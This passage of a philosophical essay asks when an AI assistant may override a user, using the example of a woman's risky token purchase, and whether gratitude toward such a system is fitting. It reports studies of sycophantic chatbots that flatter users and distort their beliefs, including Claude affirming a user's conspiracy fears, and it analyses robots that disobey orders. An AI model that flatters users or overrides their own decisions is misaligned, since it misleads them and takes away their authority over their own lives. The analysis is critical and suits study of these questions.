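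None of these figures accounts for Ana's authority over her own money. Her order counts only as evidence about her welfare, so an assistant that knew for certain what was good for her would have no reason to consider it. The doctor in Groll's example likewise treated his patient's refusal only as evidence about the patient's welfare.

A designer could add a penalty for overriding Ana, say 3 points, and have the assistant block a transfer only when the expected loss is larger. The assistant would then make the transfer worth −2.6, because that loss is below 3. Van Oosterum, who weighs autonomy against welfare, could accept this approach but would want the penalty to vary with how much the choice matters to her. Groll would object that it still treats her choice as something to be weighed against her welfare. Even a designer who likes the approach needs a basis for setting the penalty at 3,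 and data about Ana's past transfers can't provide one.

### Preferences missing from the model

An assistant that works for one person for years can learn from many orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare a robot that always obeys with one that infers what a person cares about from all her orders so far and then does whatever best fits its estimate. They prove that the ideal version of the inferring robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, and that the two behave identically only if the person is perfectly rational.

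The robot's advantage comes entirely from disobeying, since a robot that follows every order can do no better than the person giving them. An erratic person has more to gain in the long run, but her orders are a less reliable guide to what she wants, so the robot takes longer to learn it. Once it has fully learned what she wants, it follows her orders only when they are already the best ones, so it would make the same transfers whatever Ana said. Someone who cares only about results might be delighted with such an assistant, but Mill's argument about living in one's own way would count heavily against it.

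The proof also assumes that the robot's model includes everything the person cares about. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which each decision had ten options and the person's preferences depended on ten features of those options. When the robot's model left out some of those features, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model included extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed.

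Ana's order would look like a mistake if the assistant's model left out her reason for giving it. Suppose the model covers only her wealth and how soon she can buy a flat. The token is bad for both, so no way of weighing them could explain why she wants it. Milli and colleagues show that a robot of this kind will never follow an order that none of the preferences in its model could justify, so repeating the order would not help Ana. If the model also included excitement, or the possibility that she is thinking of moving abroad and no longer wants a flat, the order would make sense.

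They suggest a way for the robot to detect this problem. One version of their robot, which uses the preferences that best explain the orders it has seen, should follow nearly any first order if its model is adequate. The robot therefore obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulations, and works out for each order what it would have done if it had seen only that one. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. Robots that used this test did better than robots that didn't when features were missing, and the test did not hurt performance in the long run when the model was complete.

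An assistant that keeps disagreeing with Ana therefore has some reason to doubt its own model before it doubts her. Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. Their simulated people had preferences that never changed, which is an important difference from Ana. If she wanted a flat last year and wants adventure this year, an assistant that pools all her orders could mistake the change for carelessness.

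### Answers that people like

An assistant needs a source of information about what is good for its users. Their approval is the easiest for a company to collect, and developers have long trained language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. But people can approve of answers that harm them.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such harm in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, were at Anthropic. They asked whether a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really her own, or act in ways that didn't fit her values. One AI model removed plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a scale from none to severe.

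Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of them, Claude confirmed a user's fear that relatives and officials were conspiring against him. At a rate of 0.076%, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these severe cases. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those about software.

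Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, and found that those with a moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. This doesn't prove that the users were worse off, because potential for harm describes only what a conversation could lead to. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't, and some users may want to hand decisions over. Still, an assistant trained only on these ratings would learn to have more such conversations.

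A smaller number of cases showed direct evidence of harm. In 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations, people had acted in ways that apparently didn't fit their values. Some regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had written. A typical complaint was "I should have listened to my own intuition." In another 0.048%, people had adopted false beliefs and often acted on them. Most still held those beliefs. The true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret following advice never go back to tell the chatbot.

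These cases offer little support for letting Claude overrule its users. The people who regretted sending messages Claude wrote had better judgement than Claude did. Users with false beliefs did need correcting, but Claude had been encouraging those beliefs. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI risks disempowering a user when it replaces her value judgements with its own, even if its intentions are good.

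One could reply that another AI model found these cases, so a better system might catch them as they happen. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so rating a mild case as moderate would count as close agreement. Severe cases are also so rare that even an accurate detector would flag many harmless conversations, as the invented crisis detector did. And recognising that a conversation has gone wrong is easier than knowing what this particular person should do about her marriage.

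Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide experimental evidence about flattery in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. When 11 AI models and people answered the same requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done about 50% more often. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in every post, but the models, on average, said that the writer was not at fault in 51% of them.

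They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a flattering answer or one that agreed with the Reddit readers. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had made either flattering or not. After these live conversations, people who had used the flattering chatbot rated themselves as 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain the effect.

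The live experiment shows clearly that flattery changed people's minds, but less clearly that it harmed them. Nobody independent knew who was right in each participant's quarrel, and some people apologise too readily. The experiment also measured participants' intentions just after the conversation, and these can change within a day.

Both studies show that how much people like an answer can differ from how much it benefits them. This weakens the assumption that people always recognise help when they get it, but also the claim that a system knows better, because a system trained to please people has learned from the same unreliable judgements. Neither study tested whether a chatbot could identify which of the answers people liked were bad for them.

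Flattery also affects the calculation for Ana's transfer. If her assistant spends the evening praising her nerve and her eye for a bargain, her order partly reflects what it told her. Her error rate might rise from 0.1 to 0.3, which, with q at 0.2, is enough to make blocking look better than obeying. The assistant would then be overriding a mistake it had helped cause. The company should end the flattery before it considers blocking the transfer.

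### Predicting what patients want

Medicine offers a more direct comparison between machines and people. When a patient can't make decisions, doctors usually ask a relative what she would have chosen. This practice, called *substituted judgement*, is meant to respect the autonomy she had before. Written instructions would help, but *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) points out that most people leave none, and that the instructions people do leave often don't cover the situation that arises.

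Relatives' guesses about which treatments a patient would want are better than nothing, but they are often wrong. Researchers test them by asking someone which treatments she would want in an imagined illness, and separately asking a relative to guess her answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, which covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of people. More than 90% of the scenarios concerned life-sustaining treatment. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), even close relatives rarely get more than 68% right. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of planning for dementia, gives a median agreement of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. These figures suggest that relatives usually do somewhat better than chance, although *Artificial intelligence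 and medical futility* claims that they do not.

Evidence is mixed on whether talking more within families helps relatives guess more accurately. One study of 50 pairs, included in the dementia review, linked earlier discussions to more accurate guesses. But *I Wish I Knew* (2025), which concerns older couples, reports that such conversations often fail to improve accuracy and mainly make relatives less likely to say that they don't know.

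The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed using statistics instead. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) explains, they suggested surveying many people about their circumstances, values and the treatments they would want. A model could then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would choose.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first patient preference predictor built with machine learning. The predictor used survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One version used only demographic data such as age and sex, another added the kind of information found in medical records, and a third added personal values and preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners,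 with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

The Code & Cure podcast episode *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones* puts the partners' accuracy at around 58% and says that a good number of them answered "I don't know". If the researchers counted those answers as wrong, the partners may have made fewer wrong guesses than the figure suggests. The predictor's accuracy of 70.6% also means little without knowing how many people wanted resuscitation. If 65% did, always guessing yes would be right 65% of the time. The predictor seems to have beaten the partners in this sample, but it was still wrong about the resuscitation preferences of about three people in ten.

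Critics of the original proposal had also argued that even an accurate guess based on people of the same age and sex doesn't respect a patient's autonomy, because it has nothing to do with her own reasons. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) responded by proposing a language model trained on material by or about the individual patient. *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (Starke and Jox, 2024) replied that such a model still couldn't understand and apply the personal reasoning behind her preferences. Starke and Jox later helped to build the Swiss predictor.

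In a longer defence, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) point out that some preferences may not come from reasoning at all, and that relatives make mistakes too. They admit that nobody can fully check a prediction about an incapacitated patient. There may be no record of what she wanted, she may die without recovering, and if she does recover, the illness may have changed her mind. They would therefore compare prediction methods by testing them on people who can still say what they want.

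Researchers score preference predictors by whether they match what people say they want, so the predictors can't settle a dispute with a competent patient. A predictor can beat a husband's guess about his wife, but on this measure it can never beat asking her. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* states the usual ethical rule that doctors should be guided by the wishes of adults who can decide for themselves, which leaves predictions for adults who can't.

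The calculation from Ana's case gives a similar answer even if we ignore the patient's authority. Suppose a fully conscious woman refuses resuscitation, and a predictor gives a 70% chance that she would want it. Before anyone hears from her, the chance that her refusal is right is then q = 0.3. Assuming the two possible mistakes are equally bad, overruling her would make sense only if people in her position misstated their wishes more than 30% of the time. If she misstates hers 5% of the time, perhaps because she misunderstood the question, the chance that she really wants resuscitation is only about 11%. A doctor who is surprised by her answer should check that she understood, and then accept it.

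A wish that someone wrote down years ago is harder to interpret. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care were stable, but about 30% changed unpredictably. A predictor might detect that people often change their minds after a certain illness, which would cast doubt on an old instruction. But it couldn't show that a particular patient had changed her mind, and if it was trained on earlier records, it might miss the change. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) also argues that predictors ignore the setting, the passage of time and the patient's relationships.

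Predictors can also repeat unfair patterns in their data. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* notes that Black and Hispanic patients in America are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of a history of mistrust. A model trained on medical records could treat the results of that mistrust as a settled preference. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care. Twenty-one supported predictors, but interviewees wanted to decide for themselves how to use the predictions.

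These predictors estimate what a silent patient would say. Ana has just said what she wants, so her assistant would be making a stronger claim, that she is wrong about her own good. To support that claim, the company needs evidence about how its customers' lives go after they get what they asked for.

### Testing whether an override helps

The best way to find out whether an intervention benefits users is a randomised trial. ChatGPT, for example, shows break reminders after a long conversation. A company can easily count how many people close the app, but closing it is good for them only if they then do something better, such as sleep. A useful trial would show reminders to a random half of users and measure both groups' sleep, mood and loneliness some weeks later. It should also follow up people who stop using the product, because they may be the people the reminders helped most or annoyed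 most.

The effect of a reminder is likely to be small, as it is for most nudges, so the trial would need to be large. A common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group is

n ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations, the unit used earlier for nudges. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% level of significance. For an effect of 0.1, the company would need about 1,600 people in each group, and for an effect of 0.02, about 40,000. That would be expensive for a university but manageable for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

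Limits on use are also hard to evaluate because people can go elsewhere. A teenager who reaches the end of her hour may go to bed, or she may open another company's chatbot with weaker safeguards. If the trial measured only her time on the first chatbot, the limit would look like a success either way, so the researchers would have to ask about her whole evening. They should also report results separately for lonely users, since a limit that helps most teenagers could still harm those who have nobody else to talk to.

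Moving distressed users to another model is harder to test ethically, but the company could run a trial if it really doesn't know which model helps more. Users of both models should get the same information about crisis services. A week later, the company could ask users, with their permission, how they were and whether they had talked to anyone. Measuring how well each model follows the company's safety guidelines is much easier, but it doesn't show whether users felt better or got help.

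If an assistant blocks every transfer it considers bad, the company cannot learn which of those judgments were wrong. The company could find out by carrying out a random share of the orders the assistant would have blocked, after giving the usual warnings. Customers would have little reason to object, since they would get what they asked for. If 20% of such transfers are good (q = 0.2) and customers misjudge them 30% of the time (e = 0.3), about 37% of those orders should turn out well. If 61% do, then either such transfers are good more often than assumed or customers make fewer mistakes, and in both cases the assistant should stop blocking them.

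Someone still has to decide what "turn out well" means. If the company measures only customers' savings a year later, almost any refusal to buy speculative tokens will seem justified. If it asks how satisfied customers are with their lives, it may find that some who lost money don't regret the gamble. Even a good trial gives only an average for orders like Ana's. She may know something about her order that isn't in the company's records, which is a reason to ask her before relying on the average.

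## Whether gratitude is fitting toward a system that has no regard for the user

Suppose Ana's assistant doesn't block her order this time. At 2 a.m. it tells her that the token's issuer can stop holders from selling, which she didn't know, and asks how long it took her to save for the flat. After twenty minutes of discussion, she cancels the order herself. A month later the issuer stops all sales, and Ana tells her sister that she is grateful to her assistant.

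Ana changed her own mind, so she had not refused the help. Her remark is odd because it expresses gratitude to the assistant. Regard for Ana would mean giving weight to her interests or standing for her own sake. If the assistant has no such regard, gratitude toward it may not be fitting, however much good it did her.

### Being grateful to someone and being glad

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gratitude* distinguishes being grateful *to* someone from being grateful *that* something happened. When Ana is grateful to her sister for lending her the rent, her attitude connects her, her sister and the loan. When she is grateful that it stayed dry on the day she moved house, it connects only her and the weather. "Glad" would mean almost the same thing in the second case but not in the first, because being grateful to her sister includes wanting her sister to do well and being ready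 to help her in turn.

Most philosophers reserve "gratitude" for the attitude toward a benefactor and use "appreciation" for being glad of a benefit. Roberts and Telech (2019) point out in *The Moral Psychology of Gratitude* that our standard example of an ingrate is someone who enjoys what a benefactor gave her but feels no wish to respond.

The line between the two attitudes is not always clear. A. D. M. Walker imagined a shipwrecked sailor, thrown ashore by a freak wave, who expresses his gratefulness by doing good to the local villagers, or to almost anyone. Tony Manela replies that a sailor who just lived each day to the full would not be an ingrate, and that one who helps the villagers is only more generous. Hunt (2021), in *Gratitude Is Only Fittingly Targeted Towards Agents*, sides with Walker. He finds it natural to say "I'm grateful for my splendid wine cellar, so I want to share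 it", while "I appreciate my splendid wine cellar, so I want to share it" explains the wish to share less well. If Hunt is right, Ana's lucky escape might move her to help a colleague out of debt, and her attitude would be more than gladness even if she never thought about the assistant.

According to Hunt, an emotion presents its object in a certain way, and it is *fitting* if the object really is that way. Fear of toast is unfitting because toast is not dangerous, even if the fear keeps someone on a diet. Ana's gratitude might likewise be pleasant or useful and still misrepresent the assistant.

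### Why gratitude seems to need goodwill

The philosopher Fred Berger argued in 1975 that gratitude responds to a benefactor's goodwill as well as to the benefit, and Roberts and Telech call this idea a mainstay of the subject. A power cut could have stopped Ana's transfer, and so could a thief who froze her account to empty it later. She would have kept her money either way and been glad, but she would owe the thief no gratitude. Seneca went further and said that the giver's intention *is* the benefit, and that gold and silver are only its raw material.

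Failed attempts at persuasion support the view that users' appreciation of such a system is not gratitude. Most philosophers think that a friend who argues with Ana until three in the morning, and fails to persuade her, still deserves her gratitude. If Ana would be indifferent to an assistant that argued just as long and failed, her feeling toward one that succeeded is closer to what people feel about a useful object, such as a good umbrella.

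The opposite of gratitude is resentment, which responds to ill will or indifference. P. F. Strawson called both *reactive attitudes*, which are ways of holding someone responsible for how they treat us. A user who loses control of a decision can complain to the company even if the software has no attitude toward her. But if she gains something that nobody meant for her, she has no one to thank, because the gain is just good luck.

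Stefan Riedener agrees that gratitude responds to an attitude but denies that it must respond to a benefit. In his view, gratitude is the proper response when someone shows us more positive moral regard, whether respect or kindness, than we could demand. Ana could be grateful to a friend who badly wanted to take over her finances but held back because they were hers. This account widens what she might thank the assistant for, such as leaving the decision to her, but a machine with no regard for her still fails Riedener's test, as it fails Berger's.

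Hunt defends the strictest position, that no kind of gratitude is fitting overall unless it is directed at an agent. His argument runs:

1. Gratitude *to* something is fitting overall only if that thing is an agent.
2. Gratitude to someone is the paradigm of gratitude, the central case by which we recognise the others.
3. So the paradigm of gratitude is fitting overall only toward agents.
4. If the paradigm is fitting overall only toward agents, the same holds for every other variety.
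5. So every variety of gratitude is fitting overall only toward agents.

Hunt supports the opening premise with eleven features that tend to make gratitude more fitting, though he treats none as strictly necessary. For example, the recipient got a benefit, a benefactor intended it for them and acted with goodwill, it went beyond what they could demand, the benefactor gave something up to provide it, and it began or reaffirmed a relationship. If a blackberry bush feeds someone, only the benefit is literally present, because all the other features involve a benefactor who is an agent. Gratitude to that bush is still more fitting than gratitude to one that grows only thorns, and Hunt thinks people confuse gratitude being more fitting with it being fitting overall.

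The assistant benefited Ana, but whether it intended to depends on what we count as an intention. It took no risk, and its goodwill is in doubt. Even if pursuing goals makes it an agent, that would not make gratitude to it fitting. The thief is an agent too, and Hunt argues only that gratitude requires an agent, not that every helpful agent deserves it.

Hunt argues that gratitude to someone is the paradigm because no philosopher he knows of denies that it is gratitude, while many deny this of the other varieties. He adds that its function is to draw our attention to benefactors and move us to respond. Gratitude for a sunset is a misfire of the same mechanism, since it has other features of gratitude but lacks a benefactor.

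The fourth premise is the easiest to resist. Hunt defends it partly by its results in other cases, since it also seems unfitting to envy an oak tree its sturdy boughs or to resent a rainstorm. But he accepts that gratitude for a kindness to my daughter is nearly as fitting as gratitude for a kindness to me, so some departures from the paradigm are harmless, and he gives no rule for how far one may depart. The premise also implies that gratitude for a sunset is fitting only if some god made it for us, and many people will sooner give up the premise than accept this. Michael Rush, whom Hunt criticises, thinks that a farmer alone in the universe could properly be grateful that the rain held off for the harvest.

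Even if Ana sides with Rush, the opening premise alone still counts against her statement that she was grateful *to* the assistant.

### Gratitude to mountains

Some philosophers also reject the opening premise. Sean McAleer gives the example of a prospector in the film *The Treasure of the Sierra Madre* who is grateful to the mountain where he found gold. He feels he has wounded the mountain and wants to close up the mine before he leaves. Others have described gratitude to a trusty old car or to a part of one's own body.

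Manela replies that the prospector may just be glad he found gold there. The Encyclopedia adds that he may be treating the mountain as if it could give things away. A psychological study lends some support to the Encyclopedia's explanation. According to TUN's *Why We Feel Grateful Toward AI and Nature*, people feel grateful to computers and rainforests when they perceive human-like intentions in them. If gratitude tends to come with a belief in intentions, it makes sense to ask whether that belief is true.

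Karen Bardsley's defence of gratitude to nature does not depend on imagining that nature has intentions. She holds that gratitude toward a thing is appropriate when:

- it has benefited us in a way we did not deserve;
- the benefit did not come from an accidental or regrettable feature of it.

A chatbot could satisfy these conditions better than a mountain does. The assistant told Ana about the block on sales because its makers had trained it to mention such things, so its helpfulness was no accident. If it had talked her out of buying the token only to steer her into a savings account that pays the company a commission, the benefit would have come from a regrettable feature, and she would have no reason for gratitude. It is harder to say whether she deserved the benefit. If she pays 20 euros a month for financial help, she arguably deserved to hear about the block, so Bardsley's account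 may support gratitude to a free assistant more than to a paid one that did the same.

Manela has offered counterexamples to show that Bardsley's conditions are not sufficient, and there are everyday ones too. Suppose a guard rail stops Ana's car on an icy bend. She did nothing to deserve this, and the rail did what it was built to do. She would be right to be glad of the rail and to praise whoever chose its steel, but it would be strange to say that she owed the rail anything. Manela concludes that the conditions justify appreciation and praise. He accepts that gratitude can be fitting toward natural beings with some agency of their own, such as dolphins.

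On a still more generous view, which the Encyclopedia attributes to Patrick Fitzgerald, the Dalai Lama could fittingly be grateful to the Chinese government for persecuting him, because the persecution gave him a chance to become more virtuous. Ana could then be grateful even to an assistant designed only to keep her chatting, if it kept her talking until her excitement wore off. Manela answers that the Dalai Lama should appreciate the opportunity without being grateful to those who meant him harm. This seems right, because if neither goodwill nor intention matters, gratitude no longer distinguishes people who help us from people who happen to be useful.

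Defenders of existential gratitude, which is gratitude for being alive, argue similarly but name no benefactor. Michael Lacewing holds that this gratitude is fitting as long as existence is good and nobody deserves it. Hunt objects that these are also the conditions for appreciating one's life, so they don't distinguish gratitude from appreciation.

Lott and Hasselberger (2025) argue in *With Friends Like These* that an AI companion has no good of its own. A dog can live well or badly whatever its owner wants, whereas software has only the needs that people give it, so nobody can sensibly care about a chatbot for its own sake. They use this to argue against friendship with chatbots, but it also bears on gratitude, because a grateful person wants to do her benefactor some good. A user could give her assistant a five-star review, but that would please the company without doing the assistant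 any good. The argument is weaker if some systems might have experiences that go well or badly for them, a possibility Anthropic took seriously enough to let Claude end abusive conversations.

### What regard in a machine would be

Three assistants might each send Ana the sentence "You may not be able to sell this." The first sends it to everybody who orders a token. The second sends it because users like Ana tend to give a thumbs-up to conversations that mention risk. The third has a stable disposition, acquired through training, to give weight to users' interests. It sends the warning because of what the flat means to Ana. It would have put less emphasis on the loss if she had given up on the flat, and it would have told her the same thing if the company earned a commission on the token.

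The third assistant's disposition resembles regard in several ways. It came from training, but where a motive comes from is separate from what it aims at. Ana's friends also learned to be kind, often from parents who praised them for it, and nobody thinks their kindness is fake for that reason. Some philosophers hold that a person who helps only at gunpoint deserves no gratitude, but training shapes what the system aims at and doesn't force it to act against its aims. Nor does gratitude seem to require that the helper feel warmth. A nurse at the end of a double shift may feel nothing for a patient and still check on him because his comfort matters to her, and he can properly be grateful.

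But things do matter to the nurse. She knows what pain is like, and she cares about the patient's comfort even when she is too tired to feel it. A spreadsheet can give Ana's interests a weight of 0.7 without Ana mattering to it. Lott and Hasselberger say that chatbots in general do not care about their users, and describe them as statistical models of language that mimic the way a caring person talks. On this view, the third assistant's disposition makes it reliable, and therefore deserving of trust and perhaps praise.

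Díaz and Blatter, in *Reasons to Respond to AI Emotional Expressions*, suggest a way to divide up the question. To work out when a machine's display of emotion gives us a reason to act, they look separately at features that usually come with an emotion, such as a tendency to act, an evaluation of the situation, an underlying desire or goal, and a feeling. They argue that whether we have a reason to act doesn't depend on whether the emotion is genuine. If a robot frowns just before it attacks, you should back away whether or not it is angry. A child who screams for sweets at dinner really is angry, but you still have no reason to hand over the sweets.

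To decide whether to rely on the assistant, Ana needs to know only how it tends to act. Whether gratitude is fitting also depends on why it acted, and the thumbs-up assistant and the third one differ in this respect. Engineers could test for that difference by changing what earns approval and seeing whether the advice changes too. A system that kept telling users unwelcome truths after such a change would meet part of the definition of regard, because it would be giving weight to their interests, and not as a means to good ratings. It is harder to establish whether the system does so *for their sake*. The third assistant may qualify if that means only that nothing further explains the weight, but behaviour can't settle the question if it means that the user must matter to the system.

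Respect might be easier for a machine to have than care. The assistant stops arguing when Ana says she has made up her mind, as a respectful person would, but that alone doesn't show respect, any more than a door does by opening when she pushes it. To show respect, the system would have to represent the decision as hers and hold back for that reason, which seems to require understanding more than feeling. Riedener's account, which accepts respect as well as kindness, is therefore more open to machines than Berger's. But it still requires more regard than Ana could demand, and she could probably demand that a money assistant tell her about a block on sales.

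Hunt's distinction between fit and *warrant* helps with the uncertainty that remains. If an angry dog is in the garden and I have neither seen nor heard it, fear would fit my situation, but it wouldn't be warranted because I have no evidence of the danger. Similarly, if the assistant does have regard for Ana, her gratitude may fit, but she would need evidence of that regard for it to be warranted. The assistant's saying "I care about you" is poor evidence, because a system trained on human writing could produce that sentence whether or not it was true. A long record of putting users first is better evidence of the disposition, but it doesn't show that anything matters to the system.

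Someone who finds groceries on her doorstep may not know whether they are a neighbour's gift or a delivery to the wrong address, but she can still think "if this was a present, thank you." Ana could reasonably take the same attitude to her assistant. It would be a mistake to assume that the assistant has regard for her because the conversation felt kind, but also to say that no machine could ever have regard, since people who agree on how a system behaves still disagree about whether regard consists of feeling, understanding or steady conduct.

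### Thanking the people behind the system

Ana has more reason to be grateful to some of the people who made the assistant useful. Someone at the company may have pressed for it to tell users about blocks on sales, knowing it would lose the company some trades. That person would have had customers like Ana in mind, though not Ana herself. A walker can reasonably be grateful in the same way to the volunteers who marked a mountain path for whoever came next.

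The designers may never have thought about tokens. Manela and others require that a benefactor intend the act as a benefit to the person helped, which seems to exclude good results that nobody foresaw. Telech (2026) argues that more gratitude can become fitting when a benefactor's benevolent *hope* leads to such a result. If an engineer hoped that the assistant would help people through bad nights, Ana could fittingly be more grateful to that engineer now that it has. An engineer who only wanted to meet a deadline would have less claim to her gratitude.

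The assistant also learned from people's writing. Its warning may draw on a forum post by a man who lost his deposit on a token he couldn't sell and wanted to keep others from doing the same. He wrote out of goodwill toward strangers like Ana, even if he expected them to read the post themselves. Other writers in the training data were selling tokens, or would have objected to this use of their work. Usually nobody can trace a sentence back to its sources, but Ana can be grateful to whoever wrote such warnings without knowing who they were.

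The commercial motive weakens these claims less than one might expect. Most philosophers accept that benefactors have mixed motives, and people are often grateful to paid nurses and teachers. Philosophers have long disputed whether we can owe gratitude for something we had a right to. Segal (2025), in *Gratitude for What We Are Owed*, argues that we sometimes can, because some duties require people to act in ways that express goodwill. A human adviser who patiently explained the risk at 2 a.m. could therefore deserve Ana's gratitude even though the explanation was part of the adviser's job. But if the company added the warning only because its lawyers insisted, it showed no goodwill beyond meeting its contract, and Ana does not owe it gratitude.

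The Encyclopedia also lists ways a benefactor can later lose a claim to gratitude, including demanding a return or using the favour to make the beneficiary feel guilty. A message that read "Your assistant saved your flat. Isn't it time to upgrade?" would probably do both.

### Why people thank AI anyway

People have many reasons to type "thank you" that don't depend on gratitude being fitting. One user quoted in Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* thanks the chatbot because they would talk that way to a real person who was helping them. The Prindle Institute (2025) gives a reason drawn from Immanuel Kant, who thought that we owe it to ourselves to treat animals well because callousness toward them spreads to our treatment of people. Similarly, an office worker surveyed by Talker Research didn't want to train themselves to be rude. Another thought that "please" gets better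 answers, and some people just enjoy saying thank you.

Surveys suggest that politeness to AI is common, though their figures vary widely. In a YouGov survey of more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries in the summer of 2025, 43% said they regularly say "please" or "thank you" (KTVZ, *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds*). Khaleej Times' *'Please, ChatGPT'* gives national figures from 31.1% in Denmark to 55.5% in the United Arab Emirates. The American figure was 32.3%, but TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports an earlier survey in which 67% of American users described themselves as polite to AI. In Talker Research's poll of 2,000 American office workers who use AI, the share was 86%. The questions and samples differed, and a company commissioned the office poll.

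Typed conversations look much less polite than the surveys suggest. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, classified users' tone as blunt in 81.5% of them, polite in 5.6% and deferential in 0.4%. Hedged requests also counted as polite, so even the polite conversations may not contain thanks. The surveys could still be accurate, because someone who regularly says "thank you" may do so in one conversation out of ten, and heavy users supply more conversations than occasional ones. People may also behave differently when they speak. TechRadar's *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI* reports figures from fonio.ai, a company with an interest in voice assistants, in which 55% of callers thanked the AI at least once.

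None of these figures measures gratitude. The TechRadar article about callers also cites a survey in which 12% of people were polite in case of a robot uprising, which is closer to self-protection than to gratitude.

An experiment suggests that saying thanks can change how people see a chatbot. In *Is It Good to Say "Thank You" to ChatGPT?*, participants used a chat program that offered a ready-made reply expressing gratitude, a reply that merely acknowledged the answer, or no suggested reply. Those who sent the suggested thanks reported that the chatbot had followed their instructions and made an effort, and they became more willing to use chatbots often. The thanks came after the answer, so it could not have made the chatbot try harder. A company could add a "thank you" button to build customer loyalty, and some users might then believe the chatbot had made an effort for them when it had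 not.

Sam Altman has also estimated that people's politeness to AI costs tens of millions of dollars in electricity. The Prindle Institute notes that dropping a word or two saves far less energy than not asking the question.

### Whether thanking a chatbot offends self-respect

van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, raise a moral objection to treating chatbots as if they were people. Respect between persons, on their view, is mutual: each recognises that the other has the authority to make claims on them. Chatbots imitate the way people talk but lack the moral and rational capacities that such respect requires. Someone who shows a chatbot the respect due to a person gives it a standing it cannot have or return, and so fails to respect her own.

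A manager who asked the office printer for permission to go home would be treating it as an authority over him, which it cannot be. Hardly anyone would do this, but van der Rijt and colleagues point out that people readily see chatbots as human, and that companies seem to design them with that in mind.

Kant's argument appears to support the opposite view, since it implies that we should be courteous to machines for the sake of our own character. The two positions are mostly compatible, because Ana can write politely without supposing that the assistant has any claim on her, just as she can close a door gently. But if she apologises for wasting its time, or feels she must justify herself to it before spending her own money, she is treating it as someone she has to answer to.

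Van der Rijt and colleagues may be too quick to call this a failure of self-respect. A visitor who says "excuse me" to a wax figure has mistaken it for a person, but nobody would say he has lowered himself. The same could be true of a lonely man who believes his chatbot cares about him. The objection is stronger when someone knows what the system is and still feels obliged to it, or when an employer makes someone address it as a colleague.

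The objection to gratitude is strongest when gratitude starts to affect decisions. Gratitude to a person brings a sense of owing something in return, and Ana might come to feel that, after what the assistant did for her in the spring, it would be ungrateful to ignore its advice in the autumn. She would then be letting it influence what she does with her savings as a kind of repayment. She may have an excellent reason to listen to it, because it was right about the token, but that reason depends only on how good its advice is and would disappear if its next ten warnings turned out to be wrong.

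## Gratitude for help the user refused, and what later thanks proves

When the assistant talked Ana out of buying the token, she changed her own mind. Suppose instead that she doesn't, and that her sister, who is staying the night, hears about the order at 2 a.m. and argues against it. Ana tells her to keep out of it. The sister takes Ana's phone, which is the only way into the account, and gives it back after breakfast. By then the issuer has stopped all sales, and Ana is glad she still has her 20,000 euros. Whether she owes her sister thanks is harder to say, because she refused the help.

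### Favours forced on people

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Simmons holds that nobody owes gratitude for a benefit forced on her. He makes an exception for a person who would have wanted the benefit if not for an "impairing condition" such as drunkenness, mental disorder or ignorance. The exception covers roughly the cases in which Feinberg would have let the sister step in, so Ana can owe the sister thanks if Ana would have dropped the order on learning about the block on sales.

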